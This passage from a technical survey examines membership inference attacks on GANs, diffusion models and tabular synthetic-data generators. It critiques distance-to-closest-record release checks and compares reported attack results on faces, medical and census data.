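| DCGAN | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| VAEGAN | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.76 |

An attacker who controls only the latent codes has to search by trial and error, while one who also has the generator's weights can compute which changes to the code will bring the output closer to the target image. Chen and colleagues tested this second search on images that the GANs had generated, and it recovered more than 99% of them. So when the search fails to reproduce a real photograph, the generator probably can't make that image.

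The attacker's level of access mattered most for a plain variational autoencoder, where the calibrated attack had an AUC of 0.54 with generated images only, 0.73 with control of the latent codes and 0.94 with the weights. Both the autoencoder and VAEGAN learn by rebuilding individual training images, which encourages them to store those images. Little of what they store appears in random samples, so withholding the weights protects members far more than one would expect from the quality of the pictures.

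### How much calibration helps

When the attacker had only generated images, calibration raised the AUC on faces by at most 0.01. When the attacker had the weights, it raised the AUC by 0.09 for the progressive GAN and 0.13 for VAEGAN. Chen and colleagues report a VAEGAN gain of 0.2 in their text, but their table does not support that figure. One likely reason for the difference between the two attacks is that the closest of 20,000 random faces may be near or far by chance, and subtracting a second distance that also depends on chance can't remove that noise. The attacker with the weights also trained a reference generator of the same design as the target, which the attacker with only generated images could not do.

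Calibration improved release-only attacks much more on two collections that contain no images. On hospital records from 2,048 intensive-care patients, it raised the AUC against WGAN-GP from 0.68 to 0.84. On the location histories of 2,048 Instagram users, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.72. A publisher who ran only the raw distance test on the location data would have concluded that the release revealed almost nothing.

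### Photographs of the same person

Chen and colleagues split CelebA in two ways. In the random split, some photographs of a person could be in the training set while others were not. In the identity split, a person's photographs were either all in the training set or all left out.

The identity split is easier for the attacker. Under a random split, a non-member may be another picture of someone whose face the generator has already learned, so it may also lie close to the output. Moving from the random split to the identity split raised the release-only AUC from 0.51 to 0.53 for both of the better GANs and barely changed it for the other two. When the attacker controlled the latent codes, the AUC for WGAN-GP rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

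Medical datasets usually resemble the identity split, because hospitals tend to include many slices from the same patient's scan. An audit that divides slices at random will put neighbouring slices on both sides of the split and may underestimate the risk to the patient.

### Noise without a meaningful guarantee

As a defence, Chen and colleagues trained the progressive GAN with differential privacy, using the most noise that still gave good pictures. The resulting ε was above 10¹⁰. At that value, the formal limit on an attack's true positive rate is far above 100% at any measurable false positive rate, so the guarantee doesn't constrain attacks.

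The training still reduced the attacks' success. With 20,000 training faces, the calibrated AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.59 for the attacker with weights, and from 0.54 to 0.53 for the attacker with only generated images. With 2,048 faces, the AUC for the attacker with only generated images fell from 0.79 to 0.68. It fell only to 0.99 with 256 faces and stayed at 1.00 with 128 or 64, so the defence did almost nothing where members were most exposed. Training also took about ten times as long.

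The noisy training probably reduced overfitting, which these attacks depend on. But without a useful ε, there is no guarantee that a better attack wouldn't recover what they missed.

### Do these attacks carry over to diffusion models?

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of image generation. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, leave *GAN-Leaks* and similar attacks out of their experiments on the grounds that they "do not transfer well to diffusion models". They base this claim on *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* rather than on their own tests. In that paper, the release-only form of *GAN-Leaks* was right 50.7% of the time on a diffusion model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

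The attack would probably also have failed on a GAN with that many training images. Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, ran it on a diffusion model and a DCGAN, each trained on 12,000 images, with 12,000 generated images to search. The AUC was 0.503 for the diffusion model and 0.495 for the DCGAN on faces, and 0.503 and 0.497 on CIFAR-10. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise describes *GAN-Leaks* as accurate on sets of fewer than 1,000 images and weaker on large ones.

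With smaller training sets, the attack can do better on diffusion models than on GANs. Zhu and colleagues trained two diffusion models and two GANs on the same 5,000 CelebA faces and ran the release-only attack from *GAN-Leaks* on all four. The AUC was 0.59 and 0.62 for the diffusion models, 0.57 for a progressive GAN and 0.51 for StyleGAN. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 5.1% and 6.1% of members for the diffusion models, 4.0% for the progressive GAN and 1.0% for StyleGAN. StyleGAN's images were about as good as the diffusion models' by the standard measure, so image quality does not explain why the attack did worse on it.

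Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. A model that learns to restore each training image directly can assign very high probability to images close to it, whereas a GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's output. The results come from one dataset of one size, but they are evidence against the general claim that the attack fails to transfer. The size of the training set explains most of the failures.

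The stronger forms of *GAN-Leaks* are impractical against diffusion models because searching for the best latent code requires working backwards through the whole chain of denoising steps at every adjustment, which takes too much computation. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* recovered the codes another way and estimated that such a search could achieve an accuracy of only 61.5% at best.

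Even a perfect search would miss much of the difference between members and non-members, because it compares the query only with finished images. Zhu and colleagues added noise to query images and used diffusion models to restore them. Members began to resemble the originals about halfway through the process, while non-members could take until three-quarters of the way. By the last step, both were close to the originals. An attack that used the intermediate images reached an AUC above 0.95 on a model trained on 20,000 faces.

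Rao and colleagues use a simpler signal, the length of the noise vector that the model predicts. The attacker gives the model a clean query image labelled as slightly noisy. In theory, the model's prediction points from the query towards a weighted average of nearby training images, with exponentially more weight on the closest. The predicted noise is small for a member, because that average is almost the query itself, and larger for a non-member, because the average lies some distance away. The weights come from a kernel much like the one in *GAN-Leaks*, but centred on the training images themselves, so the attacker doesn't need a near-copy to turn up in a random sample.

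Rao and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 model released with *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, again with 25,000 training photographs. One query per image gave the right answer 83.7% of the time and identified 35.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging over 30 noisy versions of each image raised the share of members identified to 44.6% at the same false positive rate. The model had clearly retained a lot of information about its training images, even though comparing queries with generated pictures had revealed almost none of it.

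This attack requires feeding chosen images and noise levels into the model, so it can't be run on a hospital's published images. An attacker who knows or guesses that a diffusion model made the images can instead train a new diffusion model on them and attack that. Zhu and colleagues tried this on one of their models trained on 5,000 faces, using an imitation with a different architecture. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the nearest-neighbour attack on the same kind of model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the gain was much smaller, with the share of members identified rising from 5.1% to 7.3%.

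## Classifiers trained only on a generator's output

The attacks on digits and faces measure closeness with a distance the attacker chooses in advance. An attacker can instead train a neural network on the generator's output and use its score for the query image. The network might pick up traces of the training data that a fixed distance misses, and the attacker doesn't have to know what kind of generator made the images. But the network will also learn any other difference between the images it trains on, which probably explains the highest scores reported for such attacks.

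### Training a second GAN on the output

A GAN's discriminator sees the same training images hundreds of times and tends to score them higher than other real images. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, showed that an attacker who obtains the discriminator can use it to pick members out of a pile of suspected images. Developers rarely release the discriminator, so their black-box attack builds a substitute:

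1. Collect images from the target generator.
2. Train a new GAN on them as if they were real photographs. Its discriminator learns to tell the target's images from those of the attacker's own generator.
3. Score every suspected image with this discriminator.
4. Label the n highest scorers as members, where n is the size of the training set. The attack assumes that the attacker knows n.

In theory, a fully trained discriminator gives an image x the score

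**D(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + A(x))**

where T(x) is how likely the target is to produce x and A(x) is how likely the attacker's generator is to produce it. The attacker's generator therefore plays a similar role to the reference generator in *GAN-Leaks*, but needs no real images. If it imitated the target perfectly, every image would score 0.5 and the attack would fail. The attack works only if the imitation captures the general look of the target's output and misses its near-copies of training images.

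Hayes and colleagues trained GANs on a random 10% of each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the 13,233 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Of the images that the black-box attack labelled as members, 40% were members for the faces and 37% for CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. For the faces, this means the attack labelled 1,323 photographs as members, of which about 530 were and nearly 800 were not. Ranking the images with the target's own discriminator instead was 100% correct on both datasets.

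The attacker's GAN does not have to match the target's design, although a match can help. When the target combined a GAN with a variational autoencoder, an attacker using a plain GAN still reached 38% on the faces but only 20% on CIFAR-10.

The attack also used far more images than a typical release contains. The best results took 50,000 training steps with 32 generated images each, or 1.6 million images in total. Hayes and colleagues put the cost at $2,352, based on what Google charged for image queries. An attacker with a fixed release would have to reuse the same images, and the discriminator might memorise them.

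*LOGAN*'s attack also does slightly better than guessing against diffusion models. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* tested it on the CIFAR-10 diffusion model on which *GAN-Leaks* had barely beaten guessing. With StyleGAN2 as the attacker's GAN, the attack was right 54.4% of the time.

### Real images from elsewhere as stand-in non-members

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*, use an ordinary image classifier instead of a GAN. They label up to 5,000 generated images "member" and the same number of real images from another collection "non-member". They train the classifier to separate the two groups, then apply it to the query image. They reason that an overfitted generator's output resembles its training images, so a classifier that recognises the output should also recognise members.

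The non-members come from another collection because the developer of a large generator usually trains on every image available, leaving the attacker no unused images from the same source.

A conditional generator also needs an input for every image it makes, and the attacker gets these inputs from the outside collection. Zhang and colleagues split that collection in two. One part supplies the inputs, such as captions for a text-to-image model, greyscale pictures for a colourising model, or shrunken faces for a model that enlarges them. The generator's outputs become the stand-in members, and the unaltered images in the other part become the stand-in non-members. An enlarged face can therefore be labelled "member" even though the generator never trained on a photograph of that person.

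Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ten tasks, with generators that included GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models. In each test, the members were real training images and the non-members were unused images from the outside collection. The table gives some of the results.

| Generator and task | Members from | Non-members from | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion), faces | CelebA | UTKFace | 0.997 |
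| DDPM, small photographs | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | above 0.99 |
| VQGAN, images from class labels | ImageNet | Open Images | above 0.90 |
| Latent diffusion, images from captions | LAION | COCO | 0.929 |
| Latent diffusion, filling in missing areas | LAION | COCO | 0.894 |
| LIIF, enlarging faces | CelebA-HQ | UTKFace | 0.902 |

The release-only attack from *GAN-Leaks* stayed below 0.6 in the same tests. The classifier needed few generated images. It reached an AUC of 0.703 against the diffusion model trained on CelebA with only 100 images, and its performance generally levelled off at about 700.

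### Recognising the source instead of the member

In every row of that table, the members and non-members come from different collections. CelebA shows celebrities, while UTKFace covers people from infancy to age 116. CIFAR-10 includes frogs, which STL-10 lacks. A further test used a model that removes noise from photographs, with smartphone pictures of just ten scenes as members and ImageNet images as non-members. A classifier could do well on all these tests by recognising the collection, even if the generator had retained nothing about any individual image.

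The AUC of 0.997 on CelebA supports the same conclusion. The classifier trained on at most 5,000 generated faces, and CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs. Even if every generated face were a near-copy of a different member, the copies would cover only a few per cent of the collection. An AUC this high means the classifier ranks almost every member above almost every non-member, so it must be using something that CelebA photographs have in common.

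Suppose a hospital's scanner leaves the background of each scan slightly lighter than other scanners do, and a generator trained on the hospital's scans reproduces the lighter background. An attacker then trains a classifier to separate the released synthetic scans from another hospital's scans, and the classifier learns to score scans by their background.

| Scan | Hospital | In the training set? | Score |
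|---|---|---|---|
| A | publisher | yes | 0.95 |
| B | publisher | yes | 0.90 |
| C | publisher | no | 0.97 |
| D | publisher | no | 0.88 |
| E | other | no | 0.12 |
| F | other | no | 0.08 |

Two tests can use the same classifier and the same members, A and B, and give different AUCs. If E and F serve as the non-members, A and B score higher in all four pairs and the AUC is 1. If C and D serve as the non-members, A and B score higher in only two of the four pairs and the AUC is 0.5.

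The confusion also has a simple mathematical form. Let T(x) again be how likely the generator is to produce x. Let R(x) be how likely x is to turn up in the source of the training data, and Q(x) how likely it is to turn up in the outside collection. With equal numbers of generated and outside images, an ideal classifier ranks images by

**T(x) / Q(x) = [T(x) / R(x)] × [R(x) / Q(x)]**

The ratio T(x)/R(x) shows whether the generator produces x more often than the source of its training data would explain. Van Breugel and colleagues use this ratio to detect members. The ratio R(x)/Q(x) compares the two collections and does not depend on the generator. It equals 1 everywhere only when the stand-in non-members come from the same source as the training data.

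Zhang and colleagues ran one test with matched groups, using CelebA's training images as members and its test images as non-members. The AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.545 for DDPM and to 0.543 for DDIM, a faster way of sampling from diffusion models. They present this as a success because a rival attack scored only 0.516 and 0.519. But the fall suggests that nearly all of the original score came from the difference between CelebA and UTKFace. The remaining edge over chance may be leakage, but it is far too small to identify anyone.

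Hayes and colleagues had already tried almost the same method on matched data. They trained a classifier on generated images and a fifth of the unused images from the same dataset, and it did no better than guessing on the faces or CIFAR-10. This is probably because generated images have flaws that real photographs lack. A classifier can separate its training examples by those flaws alone, which doesn't help with the query images because members and non-members are both real photographs.

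In some of Hayes and colleagues' other tests, the members and non-members were different kinds of images. They trained one GAN on retina scans from patients with more advanced diabetic eye disease and used scans with little or no disease as non-members. Of the scans the black-box attack picked as members, 22% were correct, compared with 20% for guessing. When the attacker also had 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members as labelled examples, the figure rose to 81%. The same proportion of labelled examples raised it only to 60% on faces and 58% on CIFAR-10, where the members were a random subset. With the retina scans, the attacker's network may have learned to recognise the disease rather than membership.

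### Keeping the subject the same

An attacker might try to fix the problem by choosing outside images that show the same things as the members. Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic and (Un)Secure* (2025) by repeating Zhang and colleagues' procedure on pictures of cars, trucks, trains and other land vehicles.

Coscia and colleagues targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on the LAION collection of web images. They used COCO photographs as non-members and images that Stable Diffusion made from COCO's captions as stand-in members. To test the classifier, they collected real LAION photographs whose captions resembled COCO's. The caption similarity had to be at least 0.50 for a loose set and 0.85 for a strict set.

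They used the Fréchet coefficient to measure how similar two sets of images were. A recognition network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to 20. The coefficient compares the averages of the two sets and how their numbers vary together. It is 1 when the two distributions overlap completely and 0 when they are completely dissimilar. The table shows how well the attack worked as the tested members became less like the classifier's stand-in members.

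| Members in the test | Fréchet coefficient with the stand-in members | AUC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images generated from COCO captions | about 1 | 1.00 | 97% |
| LAION photographs, loose set | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.619 | 2% |
| LAION photographs, strict set | at least 0.7 | 0.650 | 6% |

With both sets, the attack was weak on real members. The near-perfect result involves no real members and shows only that a classifier can tell Stable Diffusion's pictures from photographs. Coscia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these attacks are highly effective when the attacker's training data and the test data are well aligned.

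They also describe the strict set's result as much better than the loose set's, because accuracy rose from 52.7% to 75.6%. Most of that rise comes from the mix of members and non-members. About 72% of the strict test images were non-members, so a classifier that always answered "non-member" would have been right that often. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix, rose by only 0.03.

Even the weak results may not reflect membership. Coscia and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on photographs from LAION and COCO, and it distinguished unseen photographs from the two collections with an AUC of 0.972. They treat this as an attack by someone who already knows some of the members. But the test uses nothing from Stable Diffusion, so the result would be the same if Stable Diffusion had never trained on LAION. The two collections are easy to tell apart even when both show vehicles, and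 the differences between them could explain an AUC of 0.62 or 0.65.

An attacker would not have detected this kind of difference from the Fréchet coefficient. It was above 0.95 for COCO photographs and the images generated from their captions, yet the classifier separated the two sets almost perfectly. A summary of averages and variation can miss a small but consistent difference that a classifier finds easily, so training a classifier to tell the sets apart is a stricter test of whether they match.

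### Tests that never use the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) applied this kind of check to eight published test sets for models trained on web data. Their "blind" attacks, which use only the text or captions, outperformed the best published attack that used a model on all eight sets.

One of the eight was a serious attempt to match members and non-members. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) built this test set to evaluate attacks on Stable Diffusion. The non-members came from an existing dataset that LAION's creators had made by translating captions from other languages into English. The test set's builders applied the same minimum score for visual appeal that Stable Diffusion's developers had used, then selected members whose captions were, on average, hard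 to tell from the non-members'.

The best published attack on this set identified 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Das and colleagues identified 8.9% at the same rate by searching the captions for words and phrases that indicated membership. Some single characters, including stray Russian letters, also indicated membership. Members and non-members had been matched on average, but some unusual captions were still easy to classify, and results at a low false positive rate depend on such cases.

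The blind attacks used only text, so they do not prove that the images in this set also differ. The lung CT contest avoids such differences by drawing its members and non-members from one source. When the members are a random selection from that source, an evaluator can, as another control, train a second generator on the held-out images and run the same attack on its output. If the attack detects membership, it should now rate the held-out images as the more likely members.

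### Dense clusters as signs of training data

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, propose an attack that needs no outside data. The attacker collects many synthetic records, converts each to a list of numbers and runs a clustering algorithm that groups densely packed records and discards isolated ones. From each cluster, the attacker takes the medoid, the synthetic record closest to the middle, and treats the region around it as likely to contain training data.

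Mustaquim and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to images, but they tested it only on tables of census records, a bank's marketing calls, a telephone company's customers and responses to a survey on drug use. Each table had between 1,885 and 48,842 rows. They used six generators, including a GAN, a diffusion model and a language model. Their success rate is the share of medoids that have a real training record within a chosen distance. An attacker can't calculate this without the training data, so the experiment is closer to a copy audit than to membership inference.

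The reported results are also inconsistent. At a distance of 0.1, the paper's summary gives success rates of about 45% to 60% for two generators without privacy protection on the census and bank data, and below 10% for two differentially private ones. But in the paper's table of distances, all 120 medoids from the language model are within 0.1 of a real census record, as are at least 90% of those from PrivBayes, one of the private generators.

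A more basic problem is that every generator was trained on the full dataset, which left no unseen real records for comparison. Dense clusters form around common kinds of people, so a medoid there will be close to some training record, but it would probably be just as close to a census record the generator had never seen. Discarding isolated synthetic records could also remove the best evidence about people in small, unusual groups. In a study of about 40,000 heart-failure records, van Breugel and colleagues found that their own attack worked best on one such group, patients who took a particular type of blood-pressure drug.

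### What generator-agnostic attacks gain and lose

An attack that doesn't depend on the generator's design can be applied to almost any release. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of classifier against models that draw faces, add colour to old pictures and remove noise. A publisher can't stop such an attack by keeping the architecture secret or taking the model offline, because the attacker needs only the images. If about 700 images are enough to train the classifier, most releases are large enough. Conditional generators are harder to attack this way, since someone with a fixed release can't choose the inputs.

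An attacker who trains a classifier only on the generator's output never sees how the model responds to the query image. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* shows how much information this can lose. Its attack adds noise to the query image in a reversible way and measures how accurately the model retraces one step of the process. The error tends to be smaller for images in the training set. This attack was right 81.1% of the time on the CIFAR-10 model, and 88.8% when a small network judged the errors, compared with 54.4% for the imitation GAN trained on the model's output.

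Without that signal, a high score shows at most that the query image looks like the generator's output. This may help with dataset inference, but an investigator would still have to rule out similar datasets, because a generator trained on different celebrity portraits might also produce faces that look more like CelebA than UTKFace.

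## Synthetic data that pass a distance check and still reveal members

A publisher can avoid mismatched comparisons by holding out some of its own records before training. Many publishers use such records in a simple test before release, and call the release safe if the synthetic data are no closer to the training data than the held-out data are. Several studies have found releases that pass this test and still reveal members of the training set.

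Most of this evidence comes from tables, such as census and hospital records, because companies mainly sell synthetic data in that form. The distance check works the same way on images and can fail for the same reasons. The attacks' success rates do not carry over to images, because they depend on the data and the generator. Some of the attacks rely on density estimates that fail on data with as many dimensions as an image.

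### Distance to closest record

The test is a copy audit with a control group. For each synthetic record g, the publisher computes the distance to closest record (DCR):

**DCR(g) = min over training records x of d(g, x)**

The publisher does the same for every held-out real record and compares the two lists, usually at the 5th percentile, the value below which 5% of the distances fall. The release passes if

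**5th percentile of DCR for synthetic records ≥ 5th percentile of DCR for held-out records**

If 5% of held-out scans are within 0.30 of a training scan, for example, the check allows no more than 5% of synthetic scans to be that close. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a variant that measures the share of synthetic records closer to the training set than to a held-out set of equal size, and treats a share near 50% as reassuring.

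*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Six relied on similarity tests or filters instead of differential privacy. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists many generators from published research, some of them medical, that also have no other privacy mechanism.

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) develops a version of the distance check and applies it to images. It estimates the probability that a random generated image is farther from the training set than a random held-out image is. A perfect generator would score one half, and a much lower value indicates copying.

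### How copies get past the threshold

Suppose a hospital releases 5,000 synthetic scans, and 200 of them are near-copies of training scans. The test allows about 250 scans within 0.30 of the training set, so the release passes if no more than about 50 of the other 4,800 are that close. That is about 1%, compared with 5% of real held-out scans. A generator could easily meet this condition, and so pass despite the copies, if its other images were slightly blurry or unrealistic and therefore far from every real scan.

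Meehan and colleagues found this pattern in a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST digits. They divided the digits into regions of similar images and scored each region separately. The score should be near zero for a perfect generator. One region scored −8.54, strong evidence of copying, and another scored +3.30, which means its generated digits were too far from the training set. Testing by region makes copying easier to detect, but each region contains many images, so a single copied image can still go unnoticed.

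Ganev and De Cristofaro built an extreme case from two-dimensional points. Their release contained a near-copy of every outlier in the training set, plus five times as many copies of a single central point as there were training records. It passed the DCR test and two companion tests, one that counts exact matches and one that divides each nearest distance by the second-nearest. A release that republished the held-out records would also pass, because the two lists of distances would be identical. No hospital would do that by accident, but the held-out scans also belong to patients, whom the test does not protect.

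### Comparing synthetic and real density

Distance can also mislead when nothing in the release is a near-copy. The attack by van Breugel and colleagues, called DOMIAS, scores a query by how densely the synthetic data surround it, relative to the real population:

**score(x) = synthetic density at x / population density at x**

The attacker estimates the population density from a reference set of other real records. The invented example below uses 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 reference scans and replaces the densities with counts of scans within 0.5 of the query.

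| Query scan | Member? | Distance to nearest synthetic scan | Synthetic scans within 0.5 | Reference scans within 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.10 | 400 | 410 | 0.98 |
| Unusual | yes | 0.40 | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Unusual | no | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

An attack based on plain distance would pick the ordinary scan, which is not a member. Its nearest synthetic neighbour is close only because scans like it are common. The unusual member has no synthetic scan closer than 0.40, so a release test with a threshold of 0.30 would not flag any of its neighbours. But it has six synthetic neighbours, when the population would suggest about one, and that ratio reveals that it is a member.

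An overfitted generator puts a few extra images around each training image. Five extra images barely change the count around an ordinary scan that already has 400 synthetic neighbours, but they multiply the count around an unusual one. The ratio of synthetic to reference neighbours is also least reliable around unusual scans, because there are so few images to count. If the reference set happened to contain three similar scans instead of one, the unusual member's score would fall from 6 to 2.

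The calibrated attack in *GAN-Leaks* corrects for easy images in a similar way, but it uses only the nearest output of each of two generators, while DOMIAS uses the whole local density. The DOMIAS ratio also doesn't depend on how the attacker represents the data. Stretching one part of the space to twice its width halves both densities there and leaves their ratio unchanged, but changes the distances. The ratio is exactly independent of the representation only for the true densities, which an attacker has to estimate.

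Van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on their heart-failure records, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Among the 20% of records that DOMIAS scored highest, 86.2% were members. The figure was 74.9% for the uncalibrated nearest-neighbour attack from *GAN-Leaks* and 57.0% for the calibrated one, so a crude calibration can make an attack less accurate.

DOMIAS's extra success against the small cluster of patients on one type of blood-pressure drug came mostly from the reference set. Nearly all the older attacks failed to show the extra risk, and most made this group look safer than average, so a publisher who relied on them would have misjudged which patients were most at risk. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that such sparse regions of the data may correspond to ethnic minorities and other underrepresented groups.

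The DOMIAS paper also includes one experiment on images. A variational autoencoder trained on 1,000 CelebA faces generated 10,000 synthetic faces, and another 10,000 real faces served as the reference set. Density estimation is difficult for whole images, so each face was first compressed to 128 numbers. DOMIAS had the highest AUC, and most of the older attacks did little better than guessing. Among the 2% of faces it scored highest, 65.7% were members, compared with 54.8% for the next-best attack, *LOGAN*. The DOMIAS figure varied by about 12 percentage points between runs, so this is only modest evidence that the method works on images.

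The attack can work with an imperfect reference set. In another test on the heart-failure data, the training set contained only people with diabetes, while the reference set also included people without it. A small mismatch weakened the attack only slightly, and even with a moderate mismatch, the attack worked better with the reference set than without it. As in *GAN-Leaks*, every attack fell to nearly chance level when the training set was large enough.

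### Tables that passed and still leaked

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence against the release test in *The DCR Delusion*. They used three generators on each of three tables to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. For seven of the nine combinations of generator and table, every dataset passed the DCR test and both companion tests.

They then attacked 100 outliers in each table. For each target record, the attacker trains 1,000 imitation generators, half with the record and half without. A classifier learns to distinguish the two groups using counts of the synthetic records that match the target on various subsets of columns. For most of the nine combinations, the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 on a significant share of the outliers, and for some records it was above 0.8.

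Attacking only outliers exaggerates the typical risk, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records in one census sample. The attack's AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200. Every release in that experiment passed the distance check, and would have passed at any percentile up to the 10th.

Diffusion models for tables gave similar results. Yao and colleagues trained 20 models, ten of each of two kinds, and all 20 releases passed the DCR test. On at least ten of the releases, an attacker with the model's weights identified more than 20% of members without a false accusation. An attacker with only generated data identified more than 5% on most of the releases. Each test had only 200 non-members, so "without a false accusation" means a false positive rate below about 0.5%, not zero.

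A release can pass a distance check and still reveal that someone was in the training data. In one census table, only one person's country of birth was "Holland-Netherlands". When a GAN was trained with this person's record, 92% of its releases contained that value. When it was trained without the record, none did. An attacker who checked only for that value would achieve an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.94. The synthetic records with the value were not especially close to the real one, because they differed from it in other columns and the distance weighted every column equally.

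Something similar could happen with images. If only one patient in the training set had a rare implant, a synthetic scan showing that implant might reveal that the patient was in the training set, even if it looked quite different from the patient's own scan. The attacker would have to know that the implant was unique, which is much harder to establish than whether an entry in a column is unique.

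Yao and colleagues also conclude that the average DCR is not a useful measure of how much a release leaks, but their evidence for this is weaker. In one comparison, the generators' training sets differed by only one record, so the average distance was unlikely to vary much. The other used ten releases per type of diffusion model, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The highest correlation they found, 0.47, was in the opposite direction to the one a distance check assumes, as releases farther from the training data tended to leak more.

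### Attackers who have only the release

A publisher can block attacks that imitate the generator by keeping its design secret, but the local likelihood attack by Ward and colleagues needs no imitation. The attacker fits a smooth density to the reference set, adds the query x and fits it again, then checks whether the synthetic records near x have become more likely:

**score(x) = sum over the 10 synthetic records s nearest to x of [log density of s with x − log density of s without x]**

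A synthetic record raises the score if it is close to x and few reference records are nearby. DOMIAS measures the same pattern, but only at x. The new attack can therefore use several loose imitations of a training record when none is a near-copy.

Ward and colleagues compared nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic tabular datasets from nine kinds of generator. The table shows how often each of three attacks had the best AUC of the nine, and how each did on average over the 100 runs with the most leakage.

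| Attack | Best AUC of the nine | Mean AUC, 100 leakiest | Members identified at a 1% false positive rate, 100 leakiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local likelihood | 38.6% | 0.589 | 5.3% |
| Plain nearest distance | 9.0% | 0.579 | 4.0% |
| DOMIAS | 10.0% | 0.546 | 2.4% |

The local likelihood attack ranked first most often, but its lead over plain distance was small where leakage was greatest. DOMIAS did worse than plain distance there, even though it has a stronger theoretical basis. One reason is that 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUC came from a single generator that often makes near-exact copies of its training records. For a near-exact copy, the nearest neighbour already provides all the evidence. In simulations, the attacks performed about equally well on near-exact copies, the ten-neighbour version performed best on looser copies, and all of them failed on very loose ones.

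These AUCs are far below the highest that Yao and colleagues report, so keeping the generator's design secret probably helps. It is unclear how well the local likelihood attack would work on images, because its density estimates worked on tables with up to about 100 dimensions, while an image embedding often has several hundred. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images, uses a simpler attack that also combines several neighbours. This attack averages the query's highest embedding similarities to the released images and needs no density estimate.

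Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, keep the plain nearest distance and turn it into a probability. The publisher measures the distance from each member to its nearest synthetic record, does the same for held-out records, and fits a smooth curve to each set of distances. If m(d) and u(d) are the heights of the two curves at distance d, and half the queries are members, then

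**probability of membership = m(d) / (m(d) + u(d))**

This audit was about 50% accurate for four of six generators trained on UK census data, and 97.5% accurate for a Bayesian network (a model of how columns depend on each other) trained on roughly 460,000 Texas hospital records. It is hard to see how such a model could memorise so many records that well. The 97.5% figure would be more credible if a classifier that never sees the synthetic data couldn't tell the two halves of the real data apart.

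A real attacker doesn't know which records are members, so Pathak and colleagues' version for attackers estimates the labels by splitting the records at a distance threshold, then fits the two curves. The resulting probability always falls as the distance grows, so it ranks the records just as distance does and can't improve the AUC. They report better F1 scores than a plain threshold gives, but on the hospital data those scores only approach 0.67, the score on a balanced test from calling every record a member.

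They also report that the audit of some census releases identified 10% to 100% of members at a false positive rate of one in a million. The test had only about 85,000 non-members, so it could not measure a rate that low. The distances took no more than 14 different values, so the reported detection rates are probably an artefact of drawing a curve through so few points. The method's main advantage is speed, since it requires no imitation generators.

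### What the test's own answers reveal

Some companies let customers generate as many synthetic datasets as they like and see the test scores for each one. Ganev and De Cristofaro show that these scores can reveal more about the training set than the synthetic data do. The test compares each dataset with the training records and adds no noise to the result. A customer who can submit an edited dataset can therefore add a record to it and tell from the change in score whether that record is in the training set.

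This attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators tested. Three established attacks on the same outlier, including DOMIAS, had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95. With many more queries, Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in each dataset. On MNIST, they recovered at least 80% of 488 unusual digits to within a pixel, although no generated outlier had come within five pixels of a real training digit.

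Training the generator with differential privacy did not help, because the leak came from the test and not from the generator. On a small census table, the attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers with ε as low as 0.1. A hospital that publishes one release and one score reveals much less. With a single query, the attack found 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smallest census table, and most of its guesses were wrong. It found none in the other datasets.

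Deleting synthetic records that are too close to real ones can also leak information about the real ones, because it leaves a hole around each. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* warns against this even though it recommends distance checks. Ganev and De Cristofaro could see the holes in two dimensions after drawing 100,000 datasets. A few thousand images would probably be too sparse to show the holes.

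### A cheap alarm and a guarantee

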